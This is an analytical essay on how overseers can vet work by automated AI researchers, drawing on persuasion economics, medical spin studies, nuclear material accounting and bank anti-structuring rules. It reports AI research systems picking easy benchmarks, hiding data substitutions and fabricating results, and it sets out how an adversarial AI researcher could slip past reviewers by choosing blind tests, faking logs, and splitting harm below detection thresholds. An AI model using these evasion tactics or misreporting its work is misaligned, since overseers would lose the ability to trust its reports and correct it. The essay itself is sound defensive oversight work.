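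A high approval threshold offers no protection if the reviewer's confidence exceeds it before they read the report. A reviewer who believes that 95% of results are sound, and needs to be only 90% confident to approve one, will approve a report that contains no useful evidence. A researcher seeking approval should then avoid any test that could change the reviewer's mind. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of projects without incident could easily become this confident.

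Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the researcher commits to a test before it knows the outcome, that the reviewer knows which test it chose, and that the researcher reports the outcome truthfully. This commitment assumption can be relaxed somewhat, because the results are the same if the researcher can conceal outcomes but can't fake them, provided the reviewer still knows which test it ran. They also prove that no other way of communicating would win more approvals from a reviewer who reasons correctly, so 60% is a ceiling for that reviewer, but not for one who takes the report at face value.

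### When silence counts as bad news

Reviewers can sometimes force a researcher to disclose what it would prefer to hide. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesperson who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, the salesperson's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Suppose a safety test gives scores from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the researcher can either report its score or leave it out. If it left out every score of 5 or below, the reviewer would treat a missing score as a 3, the average of 1 to 5. A researcher with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to report it. The reviewer would now treat a missing score as a 2, the average of 1 to 3, so a researcher with a 3 would report it too. This continues until a missing score can only mean a 1. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially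 the same argument.

Reviewers at a gate should treat every missing result as a failure. If the plan listed eight benchmarks and the report covers three, they should assume the method failed on the other five until they see the scores.

The argument fails if the reviewer can't tell that anything is missing. Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have told you everything". An automated researcher that can run experiments outside the log can discard unfavorable results without anyone knowing to ask about them.

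When a reviewer can't take in every result, the researcher can sway approval by choosing which ones to report. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can absorb only k pieces of information, the seller can be expected to report the k most favourable. Suppose a researcher runs 20 evaluations of a method that does nothing and reports the best three. Those three will average about 1.5 standard errors above zero by luck alone. If the researcher had run only three evaluations, results that good would occur only about 1% of the time. A reviewer who knows about all 20 can allow for the selection, but one who knows about only three will see what looks like strong evidence that a useless method works.

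Sceptical reviewers also can't uncover results that the researcher never obtained. A researcher that expects its method to fail a demanding test can skip the test and have nothing to conceal. Reviewers therefore have to specify which tests the researcher must run, as well as ask for the results of those it has run.

### Stopping when the evidence looks good enough

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the researcher picks one test and must accept its result, but real researchers can keep experimenting until the results look good. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this with a drug company that pays for trials and a regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. Each new result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the drug's quality. The company gains the same from approval whether or not the drug works.

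If the company can apply only once, and the regulator must then approve or reject, the company stops its research as soon as the estimate reaches the lowest level at which the regulator would approve. It gives up if the estimate falls so low that further trials aren't worth their cost. As the costs of research and delay approach zero, the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's, even though the company never committed to anything. In the example with the gate, the estimate starts at 30% and ends at either 50% or zero. A correct estimate must still average 30% across all cases, so it reaches 50% in 60% of them.

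Experiments in automated research often cost very little. An agent that costs $4 an hour, like those in Chen and colleagues' pipeline, can keep adding experiments until the evidence just meets the reviewer's standard.

Henry and Ottaviani then give the regulator more power. If the regulator can ask for further evidence, it demands more than the minimum, but the company also gives up sooner on doubtful drugs. If the regulator can commit to a standard before research begins, it chooses one slightly more lenient than the one it would otherwise insist on. This keeps the company researching for longer, and both sides benefit. When research costs nothing and neither side loses by waiting, this commitment leads to full information, with no wrong approvals or rejections.

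The ranking can reverse when research is expensive or delay is harmful, because a strict regulator discourages research and holds back good drugs. The model therefore supports a high standard, announced in advance by overseers, for cheap experiments by AI agents. The case is weaker for a training run that costs millions of dollars, where a high standard might stop the researcher from investigating a promising method.

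Henry and Ottaviani note in a footnote that the company can keep its results private without changing the outcome, as long as it can prove whatever it discloses and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. Overseers at a gate can get similar information from a computing cluster's own records, if the researcher can't edit them. If those records show 40 training runs and the report describes six, reviewers can assume the missing 34 went badly.

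### What spin does to expert readers

The best direct evidence on framing comes from medicine, where "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) describes a randomised trial of its effect on clinicians. The investigators took abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from published cancer trials with no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, and rewrote each one without the spin. They had 150 clinicians read an abstract with spin and another 150 read one without. None of the clinicians knew the hypothesis, and all had written up or run trials or reviewed French research grants.

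The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, both in the lower half of the scale. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). This is a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with almost no effect.

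The readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. They seem to have noticed a problem with the trials and still had a higher opinion of the treatment. Reviewers at a gate therefore can't assume that spotting a weak method will keep them from being swayed by the study's conclusion.

*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) found that spin had a larger effect on people without medical training. In each trial, 300 patients or carers read a news story about a drug study. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for studies that hadn't yet reached human trials, and 7.6 and 5.8 for early human trials. These effects are more than twice as large as the one among clinicians. The clinicians read abstracts, which differ from news stories in many ways, so the whole gap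 can't be attributed to expertise. But a reviewer working outside their own field may respond more like the patients than the clinicians.

These readers gave opinions but did not have to approve anything, and evidence on actual decisions is scarce. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports on spin and found only two that examined its effect on readers, one of which looked at actual decisions. That report compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the US drug regulator's own reviews. In the three unsuccessful trials whose articles contained spin, the regulator had judged the results questionable or negative. Three trials are very few, but they suggest that an approver with its own analysis can reach a different verdict from the article's.

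*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory game that is closer to an approval gate. One player acted as a researcher who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and another decided whether to approve. The researchers manipulated their samples much as theory predicts, but the evaluators did not respond as it predicts. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate, although in theory it should sometimes have backfired. Manipulation hurt the evaluators who leaned against approval from the start, as a safety reviewer should.

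*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that changing the rhetoric without changing the content also shifts the scores AI reviewers give, so having a model read the report doesn't avoid this problem.

### Misleading safety assessments without sabotage

Human researchers spin their results without plotting against the reader, and AI researchers may do the same. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

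Their argument starts from the company's need for a reliable estimate of the probability that its next model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Some of the work behind that estimate is easy to check, such as getting a program to run. Other parts are what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Nobody can settle this by giving the large model a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does.

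Training makes the problem worse, because it rewards agents for work that people approve. Suppose an agent begins with equal numbers of two kinds of error, and reviewers catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. If training removes the errors that reviewers catch, 90% of the remaining errors will be of the kind they usually miss, even if the agent doesn't intend this.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts "scheming test" in the name of an evaluation file, from which the model under evaluation could learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not check for it.

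Even if every study is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. A safe model passes every study, while a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten. The probability of scheming is then about 2.2%, about 200 times as high, and further studies based on the same theory would barely lower it.

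In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company could deploy a dangerous model before that happens.

Their paper makes an argument about future agents and doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss now. They accept that human research has the same weaknesses and that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. But AI research systems already produce misleading reports. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that couldn't have appeared in the systems' training data.

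When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 benchmarks, 47% of the benchmarks it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see those scores. It and a second system also sometimes tested their methods on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the finished paper. In one case, the log recorded a harmless reason for this, faster prototyping.

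Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiments to report. They took five experiments from a project and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Both systems still favoured the experiments with the best test scores, even when the other evidence was weak. Choosing experiments by their test scores inflates the reported result, because some of those scores are good by luck. The systems didn't look at test data during training, though, and the researchers found no sign that they deliberately reported only flattering metrics. Both systems are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

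### What an adversary would add

Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave sabotage out of their analysis. An adversarial researcher would have the advantages they describe and would also know where the flaw is. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the researcher doesn't know whether its result is sound, and an unsound one passes the lenient test 43% of the time. A saboteur could choose a test that is certain to miss its flaw. For example, if it had trained the model to be honest only on questions in a certain format, it could propose a benchmark in that format. The benchmark might look rigorous because it catches 90% of ordinary bad methods, but it would never catch this one.

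A saboteur could also create correlated evidence on purpose. It could corrupt one dataset, base ten studies on it, and vary their methods enough to make them look independent. If it had access to past decisions, it could learn which graphs and phrases tend to come before an approval. It could also lie. All the economic models above assume that researchers can't fabricate results, so their limits don't apply to an adversary that can write its own logs.

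### Fixing the metrics in advance

Overseers can require the researcher to name its metrics and analysis before it sees any results, which is called preregistration. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking significant on each of 20 independent metrics, it has a 64% chance of looking significant on at least one. Choosing one metric in advance keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%.

Preregistration doesn't prevent the kind of persuasion that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe if the researcher chooses the metrics. They give registered clinical trials as an example of the commitment in their model. The researcher could register a lenient test in advance, and 30% of all results could still be unsound yet win approval. At the plan gate, people should therefore select the metrics themselves, as Chen and colleagues did with their benchmarks, and keep at least one test hidden from the researcher.

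Preregistration also doesn't control the wording of the report. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* examined 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer and found spin in 25 of them, or 35%. None of the 71 had switched its analysis, but 20 reports described unfavourable results in optimistic language, and 12 drew attention to secondary outcomes. Fixing the main outcome beforehand may have prevented switching, but the review can't prove this without a comparison group.

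People can limit the influence of wording by deciding in advance what score would justify approval. A separate program can then calculate the score, and reviewers can compare it with that threshold before they read the researcher's account. Someone also has to check that the researcher followed the plan, since the systems Luo and colleagues tested sometimes replaced the metric they had been given. Good research plans do change, so reviewers don't have to reject a result automatically when the researcher deviates from the plan. They can treat it as provisional and ask for a new test on fresh data.

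### Reading the logs and code

Access to raw records has the clearest measured benefit of these remedies. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-run projects contained one of the methodological failures they studied. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* updates these figures to 53.7% and 81.5%, using a set with equal numbers of flawed and sound cases. The researchers had introduced some of the flaws on purpose.

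The auditor's 81.5% accuracy is still too low for it to decide by itself. As with a monitor, most of its flags would be false alarms if flawed projects are rare. If 5% of projects are flawed, and the auditor is equally accurate on flawed and sound ones, only about 19% of its flags would be correct. It might also be less accurate against an adversary, because the systems in the study weren't trying to hide anything.

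Human reviewers also benefit from access to the code, logs and raw outputs behind a paper. In *FARS* (2026), reviewers compared the system's papers with these materials and noted fabricated experimental results in 21 of 282 reviews (7.4%). Someone who reads only the text of a well-written paper can miss this kind of fabrication.

Many research systems don't provide enough material for such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A company can record far more for its own agents. The computing system should produce the records, not the researcher, which could write a log to match its report.

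Logs are also too long for a reviewer to read in full. If the researcher picks the excerpts, the reviewer again sees only the most favourable items, like Milgrom's buyer. Reviewers should choose the excerpts themselves or draw them at random.

### Independent reruns

A rerun by someone else can expose invented numbers and lucky results. If a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of a method and reports the best, its score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. Rerunning that version with fresh random seeds removes the inflation. Such a rerun would have helped with the repeated training runs that made up most of the cheating in Chen and colleagues' pipeline.

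A failed rerun is only weak evidence of dishonesty. *ReproBridge* (2026) had AI agents attempt 1,029 tasks that involved reproducing the results of machine-learning papers from their released code. The agents succeeded in 72% to 81% of the tasks, depending on which model did the work and which audited it. If a fifth or more of reruns fail for ordinary reasons, a saboteur can blame a failure on software versions or missing files. Overseers can prevent this excuse by requiring the researcher to submit a package that runs on a clean machine before they approve the work.

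A successful rerun doesn't prove the result is sound either. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) distinguishes between checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. A rerun mainly does the second of these. If the researcher removed the hardest questions from the honesty test, everyone who runs the same files will get the same inflated score. To catch this, someone has to rebuild the test from its original source or try the method on new data.

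Cost also limits what overseers can rerun. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) notes that running all the submitted code may cost more than a conference can afford. Overseers could easily rerun every winning method from Chen and colleagues' pipeline, which trains only small models. They can't routinely retrain a frontier model, so they would have to rerun smaller versions or only the final evaluation.

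### A second report by another party

Overseers can also ask a separate party to examine the work and write its own report, preferably one that makes the case against approval. This is most useful if the second party can design its own tests. Suppose that, in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the second party adds a test that is as lenient as the researcher's but makes independent errors. Out of 100 results, the number of unsound ones that pass every test falls from 30 to about 13. A result that passes both tests is 70% likely to be sound, compared with 50% for one that has passed the researcher's test and had no second test. The second test brings no improvement if it makes the same errors as the first.

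An AI system could write the second report. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised AI reviewers for finding mismatches between a paper and its code, including at least one problem the human reviewers had missed. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a tool that automates this kind of comparison for papers written by agents, first reading the code behind each claim and then running it.

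Like a monitor, the second system should come from a different developer, to reduce shared blind spots. *ReproBridge* contains a possible example of a shared blind spot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced 838 numbers correctly, but OpenAI's Codex rejected 51 of these as invalid, while another Claude model rejected four. Codex may have been too strict, so this doesn't prove that Claude favoured its own family. But a reviewer who saw only the Claude audit would have had no reason to look at most of the disputed cases.

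## How risk spread over many steps passes each gate

A second report can expose a single misleading result, but an adversarial AI researcher can divide the harm among many steps, each small enough to approve. Reviewers may then judge every step sensibly and still approve a project whose total effect they would have rejected.

Suppose the honesty test in the thousand-step project has 1,000 questions, and the new model answers 700 of them correctly. The researcher edits the test 30 times, each time removing ten questions as duplicate, ambiguous or outdated. The model gets five of each ten wrong, when three would be typical, but chance alone would produce at least five wrong answers about 15% of the time. Each edit raises the score by less than half a point, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a test this size. After all 30 edits, the score has risen from 70% to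 almost 79%, although the model is no more honest than before.

Decision gates don't stop risk from building up over many steps if each review covers only what has changed since the last one. For example, if every gate allows a safety score to fall by up to two points since the previous approval, the score can fall by eight points over four gates without ever breaking the rule.

Overseers therefore need cumulative tests, which check the total effect of many steps. Nuclear inspectors have a well-developed theory of such tests, because a plant operator could remove plutonium a little at a time.

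### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes abrupt diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use, in which an operator takes a "significant quantity" in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which the operator takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. For plutonium, this quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency's inspection goal for a plant has separate components for the total quantity missing over the period and for catching an abrupt diversion in time.

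To find gradual losses, inspectors compare the plutonium that should be in the plant with what they measure. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) uses a model plant that processes ten tonnes of plutonium a year. In five working days, about 251 kg arrives, 250 kg leaves as product and 1 kg as waste. If the plant held 451 kg at the start, it should hold 451 kg at the end. This calculation is a material balance, and any shortfall is "material unaccounted for".

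The balance is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has error. In the model plant, these errors give a five-day balance a standard deviation of 4 kg. Inspectors raise an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds z standard deviations, and they choose z based on the false-alarm rate they can accept. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, z is 1.645 and the threshold is 6.6 kg.

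If the operator takes an amount M and the balance has standard deviation σ, the chance of detection is

Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Inspectors would detect the loss of 8 kg in one five-day period 64% of the time. They would need a loss of about 13 kg to have a 95% chance.

### Testing the total instead of each period

With several periods in a row, inspectors could test each balance separately, or they could ignore the intermediate inventories and test only the sum, which is the same as drawing up one balance for the whole time. Avenhaus and Jaech proved in 1981 that, among all tests with the same false-alarm probability, testing the sum gives the highest detection probability that inspectors can guarantee, however the operator spreads a total loss M over the periods. *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*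 (Avenhaus, 1982) sets out the proof. The formula for the detection probability is the same as before, but M is now the total loss and σ is the standard deviation of the sum.

If the operator takes a total of 6 over 12 periods, and the periods have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the sum over all periods has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.46. With a 5% false-alarm probability, a test of the sum detects the loss with probability Φ(6/3.46 − 1.645), which is 53%.

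If inspectors test the 12 balances separately and want an overall false-alarm probability of 5%, each test can have a false-alarm probability of only 0.43%, which raises the threshold to 2.63 standard deviations. An operator who takes an amount equal to 0.5 standard deviations in every period then has a 1.7% chance of setting off the alarm each time, or 18% over the 12 periods. Testing the sum of the balances works better because the loss grows twelvefold, from 0.5 to 6, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only 3.5-fold.

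In this example, the test of the sum detects the loss 53% of the time however the operator spreads it, because only the total matters. No other test with the same false-alarm probability can guarantee a higher detection rate. The operator can spread the loss evenly, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, implies that no such test then does better than the sum.

Spreading the total evenly is the operator's best plan only when all periods are equally hard to measure. If the measurement errors are independent but differ in size, the operator should take an amount in each period proportional to the variance of that period's error. With two periods whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3, it would take 10% of the total in the first and 90% in the second. Similarly, an adversarial researcher would put most of the harm where measurements are noisiest, such as in a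 test with few questions.

The test of the sum performs much worse against an operator who takes everything at once. The table compares it with testing each period separately and with testing at four gates, where each test covers only the three periods since the previous gate. All three plans have an overall false-alarm probability of 5%.

| What inspectors test | Loss spread evenly | Loss taken in one period |
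|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 periods | 18% | over 99.9% |
| Four stretches of three periods | 30% | 89% |
| The total only | 53% | 53% |

Overseers who don't know which kind of harm to expect need both the separate tests and the cumulative one. They can use both if they divide the permitted false alarms between the two approaches. With 2.5% for each, the overall false-alarm probability is at most 5%. The chance of detecting the gradual loss is then at least 41%, and the sudden loss is still almost certain to set off an alarm. It is reasonable to accept a reduction of up to 12 percentage points in the chance of detecting the gradual loss in order to cover both kinds of harm.

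Adding tests can't go on indefinitely, because each new one leaves the others a smaller share of the allowed false alarms. Avenhaus reports that experts rejected a proposal for a battery of tests, one for each diversion scenario, because nobody could control the overall false-alarm probability.

### Sure detection or early detection

Testing the total can detect a loss only at the end, when it may be too late. The IAEA estimates that someone with the necessary facilities could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal weapon components in one to three weeks. Testing each period can detect a loss sooner but usually misses small ones.

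A procedure that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 offers a compromise. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero. After each period i, inspectors update it to

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − k),

where x_i is the shortfall in that period and k is a fixed allowance. They raise an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

For example, suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and six balances show shortfalls of 0.2, −0.9, 1.8, 1.4, 2.1 and 1.6. The score stays at zero for two periods, then rises to 1.3, 2.2, 3.8 and 4.9, so the alarm sounds after the sixth balance. None of these shortfalls reaches 2.63, the threshold for testing each balance separately.

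Because the score in Page's test never falls below zero, the operator can't build up credit in clean periods to offset a later loss. In a plain running total, a chance surplus in the early periods can hide a later loss. Simulations that Avenhaus cites suggest that Page's test is likely to react quickly when a steady loss begins after a long time without any. This is useful against an AI researcher that behaves well until people trust it.

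In the example with 12 periods, separate tests would give a false alarm about once in 234 periods if run indefinitely, and would take 60 periods on average to detect a steady loss of 0.5. By a standard approximation, Page's test can detect that loss after about 20 periods with the same rate of false alarms, but it would still often miss the loss within the 12 periods. An operator who knows k can also keep the average loss below k, so the score keeps returning to zero. A test of the total is still necessary to detect such a slow loss.

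Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compare Page's test with other sequential tests, which allow a decision after every observation. They note that these tests detect a loss sooner on average than fixed-length tests. But *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* says that no procedure can give inspectors both the most sensitive and the most timely detection. Avenhaus quotes a 1981 statement that the IAEA never gives timeliness the same weight as sensitivity.

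Open-ended tests also never produce a final verdict. States that have renounced nuclear weapons want inspectors to declare at fixed dates, such as the end of each year, that no material is missing. Reviewers at a decision gate similarly have to approve or reject the work. They can test the total at the gate and run something like Page's test between gates, mainly to catch gradual harm that must be stopped before the next gate, such as data leaving the company a little at a time.

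### Errors that repeat every time

The example with 12 periods assumes that errors are independent and so partly cancel, but some errors are correlated. A badly calibrated instrument that reads 1% too high this week will probably do so next week too, and its errors add up just as a steady theft would.

Over 60 five-day periods, the model plant's balance has a standard deviation of about 21 kg if inspectors recalibrate the measurements after every period and lasting errors in the inventory are negligible. If nobody recalibrates anything, the standard deviation is 154 kg. A test of the total would then detect a loss of 50 kg, more than six significant quantities, only about 9% of the time. The theorem also covers correlated errors, so no other test could guarantee a higher detection rate.

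Avenhaus and colleagues found tests that do far better against particular kinds of loss. They considered nine patterns in which the plant loses 50 kg. Testing the running total after each period detected 6% to 12% of these losses. Adjusting each balance for what the earlier balances predicted, and then applying a two-sided version of Page's test, detected at least 94% of the losses in every pattern.

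But in all nine patterns, at least 20 of the 60 periods had no loss, so the test could compare periods with losses to periods without. If an operator takes almost the same amount in every period, there are no loss-free periods to compare, and the theft looks just like the error from a badly calibrated instrument.

Research reviewers have the same difficulty if they judge every step with one flawed benchmark. More measurements of the same kind barely help, as with correlated evidence. Reviewers could learn more from an occasional check against a new honesty test written by people outside the project than from hundreds more runs of the old benchmark.

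### Random audits of divided harm

Splitting has a cost for the adversary when people audit steps at random, because every part is another chance for reviewers to find something. Suppose reviewers audit a share a of all steps and recognise an audited part of the harm with probability q. If there are k parts and recognising one is enough to expose the plan, the chance of detection is approximately

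1 − (1 − aq)^k.

This is the earlier sampling calculation with an allowance for reviewers' mistakes. In the thousand-step project, a is 5%. If all the harm is in one step, and reviewers would recognise it 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 4%. Dividing the harm into ten parts can raise or lower that chance, depending on how much harder each part is to recognise:

| Recognition of each audited part | Chance of detection with ten parts |
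|---|---|
| 80% | 34% |
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 8% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 1.0% |

The break-even value of q is close to 8%, a tenth of the original 80%. When people audit only a small share of the steps, splitting helps the adversary only if q falls faster than 1/k. With heavier auditing, a smaller drop in q can be enough, because catching a second or third part adds nothing once reviewers have caught the first. If people audited every step, dividing the harm into ten parts would help the adversary once q fell below about 15%.

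Whether q falls that fast depends on the kind of harm. Reviewers can recognise an unauthorised data transfer even if the amount is small, so dividing it into ten transfers would mostly give them ten chances to notice. They can recognise a bias in a test score only by its size, so splitting it into smaller biases hides it better.

The 12-period example illustrates the second case. Suppose reviewers measure a harm of size 6 with random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and they recognise harm when the measurement exceeds 2.63. If they audit 5% of steps, they have a 5% chance of detecting the harm when it occurs in a single step. Dividing it into two parts raises the chance to 6.3%, but dividing it into 12 lowers it to 1%. Even if reviewers audited all 12 steps, testing each one separately would detect the harm only 18% of the time, whereas a cumulative test would detect it 53% of the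 time.

The formula also assumes that reviewers follow up on what they find. A reviewer who finds one batch of wrongly removed questions, restores it and moves on has undone only a thirtieth of the harm. After finding one bad edit, reviewers should examine every other edit to the same test.

### Where research differs from plutonium

Plutonium can be measured in grams, so the amounts taken on different days can be added up. If an operator takes 100 grams on Monday and 200 on Tuesday, 300 grams are missing. Processing doesn't destroy plutonium, so whatever entered the plant must still be there or have left.

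Overseers can do similar accounting for some parts of a research project. A computing cluster's own records show how many hours its chips ran, and overseers can subtract the hours that logged experiments account for. The remainder is the research equivalent of material unaccounted for. A remainder of 1% in one week is probably a rounding error, but 1% every week could add up to enough compute for a substantial experiment that nobody approved.

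Many risks have no common unit. For example, it isn't obvious how many deleted test questions are as bad as one unnecessary permission to edit the monitor's settings. Overseers can assign points to each risk, but the total then depends on the weights they choose, and an adversarial AI researcher would favour the risks they had underweighted.

A second difference is that an honestly run nuclear plant should lose no material, while honest researchers have good reasons to delete questions, widen permissions and revise metrics. The cumulative test therefore has to compare the total change with the amount that honest work would produce, which nobody knows precisely. Nuclear inspectors know the size of their measurement errors from long experience, but a company using a new generation of research agents has much less experience from which to estimate how much change is normal.

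The inspectors' calculations also depend on truthful records. Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't falsify the accounts, and leave verification to other procedures. The IAEA lists several ways of concealing a diversion, including false records, dummy items and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection. If overseers measure something only at gates, an AI researcher could likewise correct it just before the gate and change it back afterwards. Overseers can guard against this by approving one exact version of the work, as the monitors in Chen and colleagues' pipeline do, and by taking some measurements at unannounced times.

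Most seriously, steps may be harmful only in combination. One step might store the questions for the AI researcher's honesty test in a shared folder, which is routine. Another might give the researcher permission to write to that folder, which it could need for saving its results. Together, these steps let the researcher change the questions on its own test. If reviewers score each step separately for harm and add the scores, the total is zero even though the combination is harmful.

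Random audits are also much weaker when reviewers must see several steps together to recognize a harmful plan. Suppose they audit 50 of 1,000 steps at random. If either of two steps would reveal the plan, they have almost a 10% chance of auditing at least one of them. If they need to see both, the chance is about 0.25%. Examining every pair is impractical because 1,000 steps form 499,500 pairs, and it might still miss harmful combinations of three or more steps.

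### Keeping a record and checking the assembled result

When overseers can't measure total harm, they can still keep a running record of changes to the things that matter most, which might include the contents of the tests, the sources of training data, the researcher's permissions and the monitors' settings. The record should compare the current state of each with the state people approved at the plan gate, because a comparison with last week's version would hide a slow drift. Like the logs, the record should come from the company's own systems.

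In the example with the honesty test, the record would show that the researcher had removed 300 questions, 150 of which the model got wrong. If the removals had nothing to do with the model's answers, the model would typically have got about 90 of the removed questions wrong. The excess of 60 is about nine standard deviations, which chance can't plausibly explain. An innocent explanation is still possible, because models do badly on ambiguous questions and honest cleaning would remove many of those. The result is a reason to read the deleted questions, but it doesn't prove sabotage. Nuclear inspectors likewise investigate an alarm before they accuse anyone.

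Tracking more quantities can make a gradual loss harder to detect. If overseers track 20 independent quantities and keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%, the chance of detecting the gradual loss in the 12-period example falls from 53% to 14% when the loss affects only one of the quantities. Overseers can keep the list short or accept more false alarms, each of which uses some of the audit budget.

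The second substitute is to examine the assembled result and ignore the steps that led to it, just as the test of the total ignores intermediate inventories. Reviewers could run the finished model on the original 1,000 questions. It would score 70%, compared with almost 79% on the edited test, and the comparison would show the combined effect of all 30 edits without anyone having to find them first.

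Checking the assembled result can also expose harmful combinations. A reviewer who asks who can change the honesty test on the day of the final run will learn that the researcher can, whichever steps made that possible. But an assembled system can be too large to read in full, and tests cover only the conditions that people think to try, so a combination that matters only in a rare situation could pass.

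Overseers still need the intermediate records to investigate a failed check. Avenhaus gives the same reason for keeping intermediate inventories, which don't improve the best guarantee of detecting a loss but help inspectors work out when it happened. In research, overseers would use the log to find out which agent made the edits and what else it had worked on.

### Adding up across agents and sessions

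The running record is of little use if it covers only one agent or one session. If 30 agents each removed ten questions in separate sessions, every session would look unremarkable to a monitor that reads them one at a time. With thousands of agents at work, removals could add up this way without any agent intending it.

Banks face the same problem. In the United States they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could try to avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. The *Aggregation* section of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count toward the total, so three deposits of $4,000 at three branches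 on the same day require a report if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person.

This rule specifies what to add up, over what period and for whom. Overseers of AI research have to make the same choices. A one-day period would be far too short, because an automated researcher can easily wait until the next day. The natural period is the whole project, or longer if several projects contribute to the same model.

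Deciding whose actions to add up is harder. The cash rule covers all transactions on behalf of one person, so a customer can't avoid it by sending three friends if the bank knows they are acting for the customer. But agents that run on the same model may share an aim without exchanging a message, and overseers may have no evidence that connects them. If overseers instead add up all changes to the same target, such as all edits to the honesty test, they don't need to know which agents are working together.

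Knowing who did what is still useful. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, explains that a bank must record the specific information it used to verify a customer's identity. Writing "known customer" is not enough. A research log that attributes a step to "the research agent" is also too vague. The log should identify the model, the session and the agent or person who assigned the work, so that reviewers who find one bad step can trace the related ones.

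Overseers shouldn't copy the condition that the bank must know of the connection. It is fair to a bank, which can't investigate every customer. But if a company had to add up only the steps it already knew were related, poor record-keeping would reduce its obligations, and an adversarial researcher would gain by hiding the connections.

Like a fixed audit threshold, the cash limit gives people a reason to stay just below it. US law therefore also prohibits structuring transactions to evade the reports (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). According to the Federal Reserve, a series of transactions can count as structuring even if it never exceeds $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

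Small amounts don't prove evasion, though. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that a transaction close to the limit is not suspicious for that reason alone. Banks should still watch for customers who split cash transactions across days or institutions. Nearly all honest research also consists of small steps, so a monitor that flagged every series of small changes would flag almost everything. Many small changes that push the same important measurement in the same direction are a much better reason for review.

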